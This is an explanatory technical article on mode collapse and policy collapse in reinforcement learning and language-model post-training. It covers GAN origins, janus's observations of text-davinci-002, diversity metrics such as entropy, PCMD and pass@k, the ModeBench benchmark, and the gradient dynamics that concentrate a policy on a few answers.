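# Mode collapse and policy collapse in reinforcement learning: causes, measurement and effects on safety

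## What it means for a policy or a generative model to collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a trained system concentrates its probability on a few of the acceptable behaviours or outputs. Examples include an image generator that learned from all ten digits but draws only ones and sevens, and a chatbot that answers almost every request for a joke with the same joke. Policy collapse is a separate problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. A system that was doing well gets worse during training, its returns fall, and further training does not bring them back. Mode collapse also occurs in reinforcement learning, but the term comes from work on generative models, which learn from examples to produce new images, text or sound.

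### Policies, rewards and sampling

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or outputs. Researchers write it as π(a|s), the probability of choosing option a in situation s. In a board game, s is the position and a is a move. In a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and a program picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. This random selection is called sampling, and because of it one prompt can lead to different answers.

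Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, a number that scores what the policy did. The return is the sum of the rewards in one attempt. The expected return is the average over all the attempts that the policy might make, each weighted by its probability:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Many versions of the return shrink later rewards by a discount factor. A language model often receives a single reward for a finished answer, so its expected return is then the average score of the answers it samples.

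Temperature is a sampling setting that a user can change without retraining the model. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the likely tokens, and near zero, sampling almost always picks the most likely one. Values above 1 flatten the distribution.

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text and has had no further training. Any later training is called post-training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early version of the now familiar post-training sequence. Human labelers wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers then ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI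 trained a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher on the reward model. Training against a reward model fitted to human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Two later methods change the source of the signal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check whether an answer is right, for example in mathematics. In many of these methods, developers also discourage the policy from moving far from an earlier model, called the reference model, which requires a measure of distance.

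### Entropy and KL divergence

Take a prompt with four equally good answers. Policy P gives each of them a probability of 0.25. Policy Q gives 0.97 to one answer and 0.01 to each of the other three. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H(π) = − Σ π(a) log₂ π(a)

For P this comes to 2 bits. For Q it is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits, and a policy that always gave the same answer would have an entropy of zero. (Papers on language models mostly use natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 of their units, nats.)

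Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in a policy's entropy during training. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so researchers usually compute the entropy of its next-token distribution and average it over the positions in a text. For language models, entropy collapse usually refers to a fall in this average.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)]

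KL divergence is not symmetric. For the two policies above, KL(P‖Q) is about 2.99 bits and KL(Q‖P) is about 1.76. If Q drops the three rare answers altogether, KL(Q‖P) rises only to 2 bits, but KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite because those answers still have positive probability under P. A training method that uses KL(P‖Q) therefore penalizes lost answers far more heavily than one that uses KL(Q‖P).

### What counts as collapse

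Suppose that each of the four answers earns a reward of 1. P and Q then have the same expected return, so Q's mode collapse can't be detected from its rewards. In policy collapse, by contrast, the average reward might drop from 1 to 0.2 and stay there, whether the policy had narrowed to one useless phrase or was producing varied gibberish. Low entropy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for policy collapse.

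A mode is a region of behaviour or output where probability is concentrated, such as one way of solving a problem. Mode collapse, as defined, requires that the lost options were "acceptable". For example, a model that is 80% confident that a claim is true should answer "probably" every time, so its certainty about that word is not mode collapse.

Authors use "mode collapse" and "policy collapse" loosely. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, uses "mode collapse" for almost any loss of variety after post-training, even a recognisable house style in generated images. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, defines it as a large rise in a model's confidence with a fall in entropy, which would also include a model that had only become more confident in a correct answer. Some writers on reinforcement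 learning use "policy collapse" for a policy that has only lost its entropy.

Three other problems have similar names or symptoms. Model collapse is the decline of generative models trained on the output of earlier ones, and *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) therefore distinguishes it from mode collapse, which can arise in a single model trained on real data. Representation collapse occurs when a network's internal features become nearly the same for different inputs. Overfitting occurs when a model learns details of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. An overfitted generator may reproduce its whole training set, whereas a mode-collapsed one leaves out much of it.

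### Where the term comes from

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into an output, for instance an image. The discriminator D receives real and generated examples and estimates the probability that each is real. Together they form a generative adversarial network, or GAN, and they play this game:

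min over G, max over D: V = E_real[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The generator influences only the second term, which falls as the discriminator gives its outputs a higher probability of being real.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data is the distribution of the real data and p_g that of the generator. Substituting this into V gives the generator a cost of −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between the two distributions. This cost is lowest only when p_g equals p_data, so a generator that covers half the data is not optimal. However, the convergence proof lets the discriminator reach its optimum before every small change in the generator, which is impractical in real training. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step for each generator step in their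 experiments. They warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator would lead it to turn many values of z into the same output, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

This happens because the generator's term averages over single outputs and doesn't compare them with each other. If D is fixed, the average is best when every output is at the one point where D is highest. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes each ordinary generator step as a partial collapse towards a single point. The discriminator then learns to give that region a low probability of being real, the generator's output shifts to another region, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. The paper compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where players who adjust to each other by alternating gradient steps at a fixed learning rate never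 converge.

Their toy experiment is now the standard illustration of the problem. The real data are points on a plane, drawn from eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring. Under ordinary training, the generator put significant probability on only one cluster at a time, moving around the ring without ever spreading out. When the generator's training was changed, the same small network soon covered all eight clusters.

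The change was unrolled training. Before each generator update, the program computes the next K updates that the discriminator would make, and it differentiates through them:

df_K/dθ_G = ∂f/∂θ_G + (∂f/∂θ_D^K) × (dθ_D^K/dθ_G)

Here f is the value of the game, θ_G and θ_D are the parameters of the two networks, and θ_D^K are the discriminator's parameters after K further steps. Ordinary training uses only the first term. The second accounts for how the discriminator will respond to changes in the generator. If the generator concentrates its samples in one region, the discriminator will learn to score that region lower, so concentrating there already raises the generator's loss. The ring experiment used K = 10, and computation grows in proportion to K.

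Metz and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which each image stacks three handwritten digits in its three colour channels, giving 1,000 possible combinations. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator and counted the combinations that appeared. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, generators produced about 31 combinations on average after ordinary training and about 327 after training with ten unrolling steps. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the figures were 628 and 817. They used unusually small networks because models of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. Adversarial training therefore tends towards mode collapse, but the extent depends a good deal on the networks.

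Mode collapse is also hard to see by looking at samples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, generators trained with and without unrolling produced samples that looked about equally good. Metz and colleagues then took images from the training set and searched for the noise input that made each generator best reproduce each image. Of the four versions they compared, the ordinary generator gave the closest match for 0.63% of the images and the version with ten unrolling steps for 61%. Losing modes can even make samples look better, because a generator that leaves out unusual cases has more capacity for typical ones.

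Another remedy for mode collapse is to change the discriminator's input. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), which calls mode collapse probably the most important problem for GAN researchers to address, recommends minibatch features. These let the discriminator compare an example with a batch of generated samples and a batch of real ones. It can then identify even a perfect picture of a seven as generated if the rest of the batch consists of near copies. Goodfellow found the method effective but delicate, and advised readers to copy the published code exactly.

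With the Wasserstein loss, the discriminator estimates the earth mover's distance between the real and generated distributions instead of classifying examples as real or fake. This distance is roughly the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it would move. It gives the generator a useful gradient even when its output hardly overlaps with the real data, whereas an ordinary discriminator would reject every generated example with near certainty and provide almost no gradient. The discriminator can therefore train much closer to its optimum between generator steps, which brings training closer to what the convergence proof assumes.

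### How the term reached language models

In November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher at Conjecture, borrowed the term to describe the lack of variety in an OpenAI model's answers. janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that training, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002. Asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, davinci gave widely varied answers. text-davinci-002 gave nearly identical ones, all to the effect that there is no one answer to the question, and it often assigned the next token a probability above 99%. It used almost the same template to answer "Are AIs real?"

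Janus first suspected overfitting: OpenAI's training examples might have included many diplomatic replies to controversial questions, and a strange question might trigger one of them. But this explained text-davinci-002's random numbers badly. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42, and janus found that code-davinci-002 usually behaved very similarly. Text-davinci-002 was strongly biased towards 97. Under other wordings its top choice changed, usually to 33 or 42, and had a probability of about 10% to 70%. When the prompt attributed the number to a fair die, the highest face was the most likely answer. A prompt that imitated a Python interpreter did produce a fairly flat distribution, flatter than davinci's, so text-davinci-002 had not wholly lost the ability to spread its probability.

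Raising the sampling temperature did not undo the collapse in the model's answers about bugs. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent but followed the old template until the first nonsense token. This is evidence against the explanation several people suggested to janus, that post-training had only lowered the model's effective temperature, because a user could then have reversed the effect by raising the temperature again.

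This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical distribution where one token has a probability of 0.99, nine sensible alternatives share 0.0099, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.0001. At a temperature of 1.4, the most likely token still has a probability of 91%. At 1.9, it has 39%, the nonsensical tokens share 51%, and the sensible alternatives share only 10%. Temperature adjusts probabilities by their size, regardless of what the tokens mean, so it cannot make the sensible alternatives more likely without doing the same for the far more numerous nonsensical tokens.

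janus also tested whole passages by editing the answer about bugs partway through and having the model continue from the edit at temperature 0. In one trial, janus inserted a claim that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance. The continuation took up this claim but still ended with the original closing sentence, word for word, which left the matter to each individual. janus called such end states attractors, a term from dynamical systems for states to which a system returns after a disturbance, and had found none like them in davinci, even at low temperatures. Not every edit led back to the original ending, and after one the model concluded just as confidently that bugs probably are real.

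These striking cases all come from one proprietary model, text-davinci-002. janus picked the prompts, and noted that on some of them the model's answers were about as varied as a base model's. The cases are good evidence that the behaviour exists, but much weaker evidence of its cause, which the post got wrong.

The original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Within two weeks janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), because several credible sources had indicated that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A footnote in OpenAI's January announcement had mentioned that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" method. Commenters under the correction soon pointed out that OpenAI had described that method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out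 of 7.

The observations are still valid, but they don't support the inference about RLHF. If anything, they show that severe narrowing can accompany supervised fine-tuning on selected answers. However, OpenAI's Jan Leike told one of the commenters that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF and already had the same habits, fine-tuning could have copied them. OpenAI did not publish enough to determine whether this happened.

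According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI did train text-davinci-003 with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that this model did not show the preference for 97, and that across four prompts for random numbers, neither the base model nor the two trained ones had consistently higher entropy. The re-test also weakened another of janus's examples, a comic story about an AI system's lawyer in which text-davinci-002 had kept making the narrator leave. The base model, davinci, did much the same in six of ten completions, though at a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output.

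The re-test is small, and it measured the entropy of only one next token. A commenter objected that this could miss the effect entirely. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 was the harder of the two models to steer and kept writing rhymed verse after explicit requests not to. The objection drew on an anecdote from janus's original post. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, had told janus about a language model that the company accidentally over-optimized for a positive-sentiment reward, after which its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model might have normal token entropy at every step and still end every story at a wedding.

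## How loss of diversity is measured

Token entropy can miss a collapse like the one in the wedding stories, so researchers have to decide whether to measure variety in token probabilities, wording, meaning, or solutions that a program has checked. These measures often give different results for the same model.

### Token entropy

Policy Q in the previous section gave four equally good solutions probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Its entropy is 0.24 bits, or about 0.17 nats. That number is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers often convert it into an effective number, which is how many equally likely options would have the same entropy:

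N = exp(H), with H in nats

Q has exp(0.17), or about 1.2 effective solutions. Policy P, which gave each solution a probability of 0.25, has exp(1.39), or 4.

For a language model, the usual substitute is token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distribution over the T positions of a text:

H_token = (1/T) Σ H(π(·|s_t))

Monitoring it takes little extra computation, since sampling already requires these probabilities. Someone with only the sampled text cannot compute it.

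Average token entropy can understate or overstate the diversity of a model's solutions. Suppose a model picks one of four solutions with equal probability, and its first token determines the other 199. It has 4 effective solutions, but its token entropy is only 1.39/200, or 0.007 nats. Another model always gives the same 200-token solution, except that it chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 20 places. Its token entropy is 20 × 0.69/200, or 0.07 nats, which is ten times as high.

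### Wording and meaning

Other measures need only the text of a model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses four of them. It samples K = 16 answers to each prompt, computes each measure over those answers, and averages the scores over prompts.

The simplest of the four counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the total number would penalize long answers, because long texts repeat themselves more. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for this:

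EAD_n = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

U is the number of distinct n-grams in the 16 answers, T is the total number of n-grams, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the number of distinct items expected from T random draws out of V. Karouzos and colleagues average the result over n = 1 to 5 and cap it at 1. Sixteen copies of a 100-token answer would score about 0.06 at most, and sixteen answers with no repeated n-grams would score 1.

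Sentence embeddings come closer to meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector e, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers:

D_emb = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

A score of zero means that all the embeddings point in the same direction. One weakness of this score is that "the claim is true" and "the claim is false" can have similar embeddings, because they share a topic and most of their words.

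A contradiction score can separate such pairs. It uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of answers, a program subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment and averages the two orders, which gives s_ij. The score is then:

D_NLI = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ_{i<j} s_ij

The score is 0 when all the answers entail each other, 1 when they are neutral on balance, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh entailments. Because the classifier learned from single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues compare the answers sentence by sentence, matching them by position. Two answers that make the same points in a different order may therefore look different. High scores are also ambiguous. On questions about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether contradictions came from a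 real range of stances or from incoherence.

The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number. Put the cosine similarities of all K answers into a K × K matrix, divide it by K, and compute its eigenvalues λ_i, which sum to 1:

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The Vendi score is 1 if all K embeddings are identical and K if they are all perpendicular to each other. Suppose that 100 answers fall into groups of 97, 1, 1 and 1, with identical embeddings inside each group and perpendicular ones between groups. The nonzero eigenvalues are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so the Vendi score is about 1.2, the same as the effective number from entropy. With real text, the groups' embeddings overlap, which lowers the score. Karouzos and colleagues compute the Vendi score from the same embeddings as D_emb, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

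### Verified solutions and pass@k

A program that checks an answer can sometimes also identify which solution the answer contains. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark based on this idea. Its verifier returns either "failure" or a label for the solution, and two correct answers count as the same solution exactly when their labels match.

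Let p be the probability that an answer is correct, and q_c the share of correct answers that use solution c. The expected number of distinct correct solutions in k samples is:

distinct@k = Σ_c [1 − (1 − p·q_c)^k]

Dividing this by the number of valid solutions gives coverage. Both figures rise with accuracy, so they can improve while the correct answers become more alike. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore prefer pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the probability that two independently sampled correct answers contain different solutions:

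PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

If n answers are correct and n_c of them use solution c, the unbiased estimate is 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [n(n − 1)]. PCMD also has an effective number, 1/(1 − PCMD), which gives rare solutions less weight than the entropy version does. For the two example policies, with every answer correct, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Q (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | P (0.25 each) |
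|---|---|---|
| Entropy, in nats | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Effective number from entropy | 1.18 | 4 |
| PCMD | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Effective number from PCMD | 1.06 | 4 |
| Expected distinct solutions in 8 samples | 1.23 | 3.60 |
| Expected distinct solutions in 64 samples | 2.42 | 4.00 |

Counts of distinct solutions depend heavily on the number of samples, so they are only comparable between models at the same k.

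PCMD is undefined for a prompt with fewer than two correct answers. In one of d'Aliberti and colleagues' training runs on algebra problems, accuracy fell until none of the 4,096 final answers was correct, so PCMD could not be computed. PCMD therefore cannot detect policy collapse. Training can also change which prompts have enough correct answers to enter the average, which can change the average even if diversity on each prompt stays the same.

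The usual measure of success under repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The true p is unknown, and putting the observed share of correct answers in its place gives a result that is too low on average, because the formula is concave in p. The unbiased method is to sample N answers, with N at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the proportion of all possible k-answer subsets that contain a correct answer:

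pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@8 is 1 − 495/12,870, or 0.96. Substituting p = 0.25 into 1 − (1 − p)^8 would give 0.90.

Variety affects pass@k only indirectly. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6%. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest has the same 50% average accuracy, but its pass@k stays at 50% for any k. A high pass@k doesn't rule out mode collapse, because a model that repeats one correct solution to each problem also gets a perfect score.

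### One prompt or many

Apart from pass@k, these measures compare answers to the same prompt. To measure variety across prompts, researchers take one answer from each prompt and compare those. The two kinds are related. If X is the prompt and Y the answer, then

H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y)

The entropy of the answers pooled across prompts equals the average entropy of the answers to each prompt plus the mutual information between prompts and answers, which measures how much the answers depend on the prompt.

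A calculator's answers should vary a lot across prompts but not at all for a given prompt. If a story generator ignored its prompts and picked at random from the same ten stories, it would have 10 effective stories for each prompt. That would seem varied enough, but there would be no mutual information between prompts and stories. Reinforcement learning can reduce variety both within and across prompts. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues that found both reductions after RLHF.

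### Why the measures disagree

Wording can become more varied while meaning narrows. In Karouzos and colleagues' creative-writing test, the n-gram score of one version of Olmo 3, an open language model, rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over post-training, while the embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who looked only at the n-grams would conclude that post-training had more than tripled the model's variety. (Repetition inside a single answer also lowers the n-gram score, which may partly explain the base model's low starting point.)

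Another source of disagreement is that errors count as variety. Suppose half of a base model's answers to a maths problem are correct and split evenly between two methods, while the other half are all wrong in different ways. The probability that two random answers differ is 1 − (0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.88. After training, every answer is correct and the two methods are still equally common. The probability falls to 0.5 only because the wrong answers are gone.

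Karouzos and colleagues separate these effects by computing diversity twice, once over all the answers (D_a) and once over only the correct ones (D_c). In the example, D_a falls from 0.88 to 0.5 and D_c stays at 0.5. If training had also removed one of the two methods, both measures would have fallen to zero. The fall in D_c would then be 0.5, or 57% of the fall in D_a, and this percentage is the share of the lost diversity that is genuine narrowing. In their data, the share varied widely by task, from under 10% on one coding benchmark to 83% on a test of following instructions.

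This method requires a way to check answers, so it does not extend to jokes or stories. It also requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, which excludes the problems that are hardest for a weak model. The base model usually has fewer correct answers to compare, which lowers its Vendi score, since that score cannot exceed the number of answers. Having fewer answers does not bias an average over pairs.

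### Scores for single outputs

Most evaluations score each answer separately and report the average. For any such score f, the average is

E[f] = Σ π(y) f(y)

If two answers have the same score, moving probability from one to the other doesn't change their average score, so this average can't separate P from Q any better than their rewards could. If the scores differ, a policy gets the highest average by always giving the highest-scoring answer. The average therefore either misses mode collapse or improves with it. A more careful judge doesn't help, because scoring answers one at a time doesn't measure how they relate to each other. PCMD contains q_c², the probability that two answers both use solution c, and estimating that takes at least two answers from the same policy.

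An evaluator can still check for a suspected repetition, for example by recording how often a model picks 97 when asked for a random number. But this check doesn't detect other answers that the model repeats.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title's term for failures that no measurement in use detects, and lists mode collapse during policy optimisation among the causes. Bajaj calls the blindness structural if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if a suitable measurement exists but nobody has deployed it. By that definition, mode collapse is usually incidental, since a developer can always sample the same prompt again and compare the outputs. Bajaj also cites Pandey's study of a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

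### When the right amount of diversity is known

More variety is not always better. D'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that a solution can pass ModeBench's verifier and still be risky or costly in practice. Some tasks, however, have a target distribution. For example, when a model simulates survey respondents, its answers should vary about as much as real people's answers do.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

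C(π) = Σ π(y)², and R = C(model) / C(target)

When R = 1, the model repeats itself as often as the target does. A value above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a value below 1 means the model is too varied. If the even policy P is the target and Q is the model, R is 0.94/0.25, or about 3.8. Swapping them gives an R of 0.27. For outputs that almost never match exactly, such as computer programs, a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces the test for identical outputs.

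One study gave four small language models questions from three large opinion surveys, along with a description of a demographic group, and compared their answers with those of real respondents in that group. Three of the models gave too narrow a range of answers, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 across the surveys. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1.

Skobelev and colleagues also had the same four models write 32 programs for each of a set of coding problems, and compared the structure of these programs with that of accepted human submissions. The two Gemma models were too narrow and the two Qwen models were too varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four. Qwen3.5-4B, however, had been one of the narrow models on the surveys. Whether a model is too narrow or too varied therefore depends on the task, as well as on the sampling settings.

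Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. After about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for all twelve combinations of model and survey. Training on fewer examples could move a ratio further from 1. Early in fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.2.

A bound explains why enough data should help:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target‖model), with KL in nats

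Supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target minimizes an estimate of this KL divergence, up to a constant, so a model that fits the target well enough must also have about the same collision probability. But the bound is loose. With P as the target and Q as the model, the KL divergence is 2.07 nats and the bound is 1.44, which is no constraint because the gap can't exceed 1. The bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only when the divergence is below 0.01.

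With limited data, the error can go either way. Let b be the difference between the average fitted model, over many repeated fits, and the target. Then

E[R] = 1 + [variance + ‖b‖² + 2 target·b] / C(target)

The variance between fits and the squared bias can only increase repetition. The last term is negative when the average model gives too little probability to the target's common answers, and it can outweigh the other two. In an experiment with an artificial language, small models trained from scratch were too varied at the smallest sample size and too narrow at most larger ones.

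The ratio can be 1 even when the model's answers are distributed differently from the group's. If 70% of a group answer yes and the model answers yes 30% of the time, the collision probabilities are identical. Comparing the model's diversity with a target therefore also requires measuring how closely the two distributions match.

### ModeBench

ModeBench, from October 2026, has no target distribution, but it does have tasks with many valid solutions and exact rules for telling them apart. Its five types of task use these rules:

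| Task | Two correct answers are the same solution if | Known solutions per problem, easiest level |
|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph so that neighbours differ | every vertex has the same colour | 4–12 |
| Reach a number by arithmetic | the expressions match after ignoring the order of sums and products | 2–8 |
| Write a Python function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | they return the same four divisors | 16–1,512 |
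| Solve an equation by choosing operations from a menu | the equation passes through the same intermediate states | 5 |
| Plan a snack within nutritional limits | they use the same ingredients, in any quantities | 8–40 |

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the effect of RLVR by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO and two related methods, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL. GRPO scores each answer against the others sampled for the same prompt. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method. On the Python task, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr.GRPO, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

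They also sampled seven commercial and open frontier models, which had between 1.17 and 1.47 effective solutions on average. On the third difficulty level of the graph task, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but two answers to the same problem were identical 95% of the time. If the answers had been spread evenly over the known solutions, two would have matched about 19% of the time. Sampling more answers did little to increase diversity. In 512 answers to each Python problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found on average between 1.3 and 3.8 of several hundred distinct solutions, depending on the level.

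Without the frontier models' base models or training checkpoints, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the concentration comes from RLVR. Some of it comes from the prompt. The harder equation problems included guidance about the order of operations. Without that guidance, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained almost one more distinct solution on average.

d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is to store one verified example of each solution that a policy finds and to keep training on all of them with equal weight. With Qwen2.5-3B, this raised average PCMD by 0.13 over Dr.GRPO alone and pass@8 by 28 percentage points. But the measured benefit can depend on the rule for what counts as different. On harder Python problems, the method added 0.43 distinct solutions per eight answers for a smaller model. When d'Aliberti and colleagues treated a divisor and its complement (3 and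 6 for the number 18, say) as the same choice, the gain shrank to 0.08, although with a more neutral prompt it was still 0.56 under the same rule.

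## Why maximising expected reward concentrates a policy

In the ModeBench experiments, RLVR usually made a model's correct answers more alike, although every correct answer earned the same reward. Part of the explanation is that expected reward contains no term for variety. For one prompt it is

J = Σ p_i r_i

where p_i is the probability of answer i and r_i is its reward. J is linear in the probabilities, so mixing two equally good answers is never better than always giving one of them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, conclude that the split between correct answers depends on how training reaches the maximum, not on the objective itself.

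### Exact gradient ascent

A language model computes a score z_i, called a logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

The same formula can describe a choice between whole answers. Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on J, which for a softmax policy gives

dz_i/dt = p_i (r_i − J) = p_i a_i

Here a_i is the advantage, the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the policy's average. The factor p_i is there because a small change to the logit of a rare answer moves very little probability. Since log(p_i/p_j) equals z_i − z_j, the ratio of two answers changes as follows:

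d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. A policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer 0.2. Its average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. The log-ratio of the first correct answer to the second grows only because the first was already more probable, at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04.

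The factor p_i can favour a worse answer for a while. In a three-action example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), exact gradient ascent came close to the optimum within 100 updates when it started from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy moved towards a suboptimal action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

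### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) base their main argument in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* on the log-ratio equation. They argue that some outcome will always have a slightly larger product p_i a_i than the others, so its probability will grow exponentially relative to theirs. This growth increases the product further, until the policy produces only that outcome. They conclude that this collapse is inevitable under expected return, whatever the exploration strategy or optimization algorithm. The equation is correct, but it does not support such a strong conclusion.

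If we remove the wrong answer and give the two correct ones probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average reward is 1, so both advantages are zero and neither probability changes. This contradicts Sinha and colleagues' claim that the more likely of two equally rewarded outcomes always receives the larger update.

When there are wrong answers, the drift slows down as they disappear. If w is their total probability, every correct answer has an advantage of exactly w, and the log-ratio of two correct answers grows at the rate w(p_i − p_j). Solving the equations for the three-answer example gives these values:

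| Training time | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer | Ratio of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 63 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3.8 |
| 570 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 9.5 |
| about 70,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.00001 | 99 |

With a small learning rate η, one unit of time is 1/η updates. The second answer's probability still goes to zero in the limit, but the ratio eventually grows like the square root of time, far slower than exponentially. In practice, most of the damage happens while the policy is still making mistakes.

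GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the sampled group. In a group of eight with one wrong answer, this raises the advantage of each correct answer from 0.125 to 0.38. With exact gradients, the division affects how fast the policy changes but not the path it takes, so the two correct answers would still have probabilities of 0.78 and 0.21 when the wrong answer's probability reached 0.01.

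Common answers do not always gain on rare ones. If the answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 were both wrong and the one with probability 0.2 were correct, the two wrong answers would each have an advantage of −0.2. The log-ratio of their probabilities would shrink at a rate of 0.04, so the two probabilities would become more even as they fell.

Collapse between equally good answers can't follow from the objective alone, because it also depends on the algorithm. Natural-gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not by how far it moves the parameters. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact update for a softmax policy, which multiplies each probability by exp(ηr_i) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Two answers with the same reward get the same multiplier, so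 the ratio of their probabilities never changes. With this update, the example would end at 0.625 and 0.375 and reach the same maximum expected reward.

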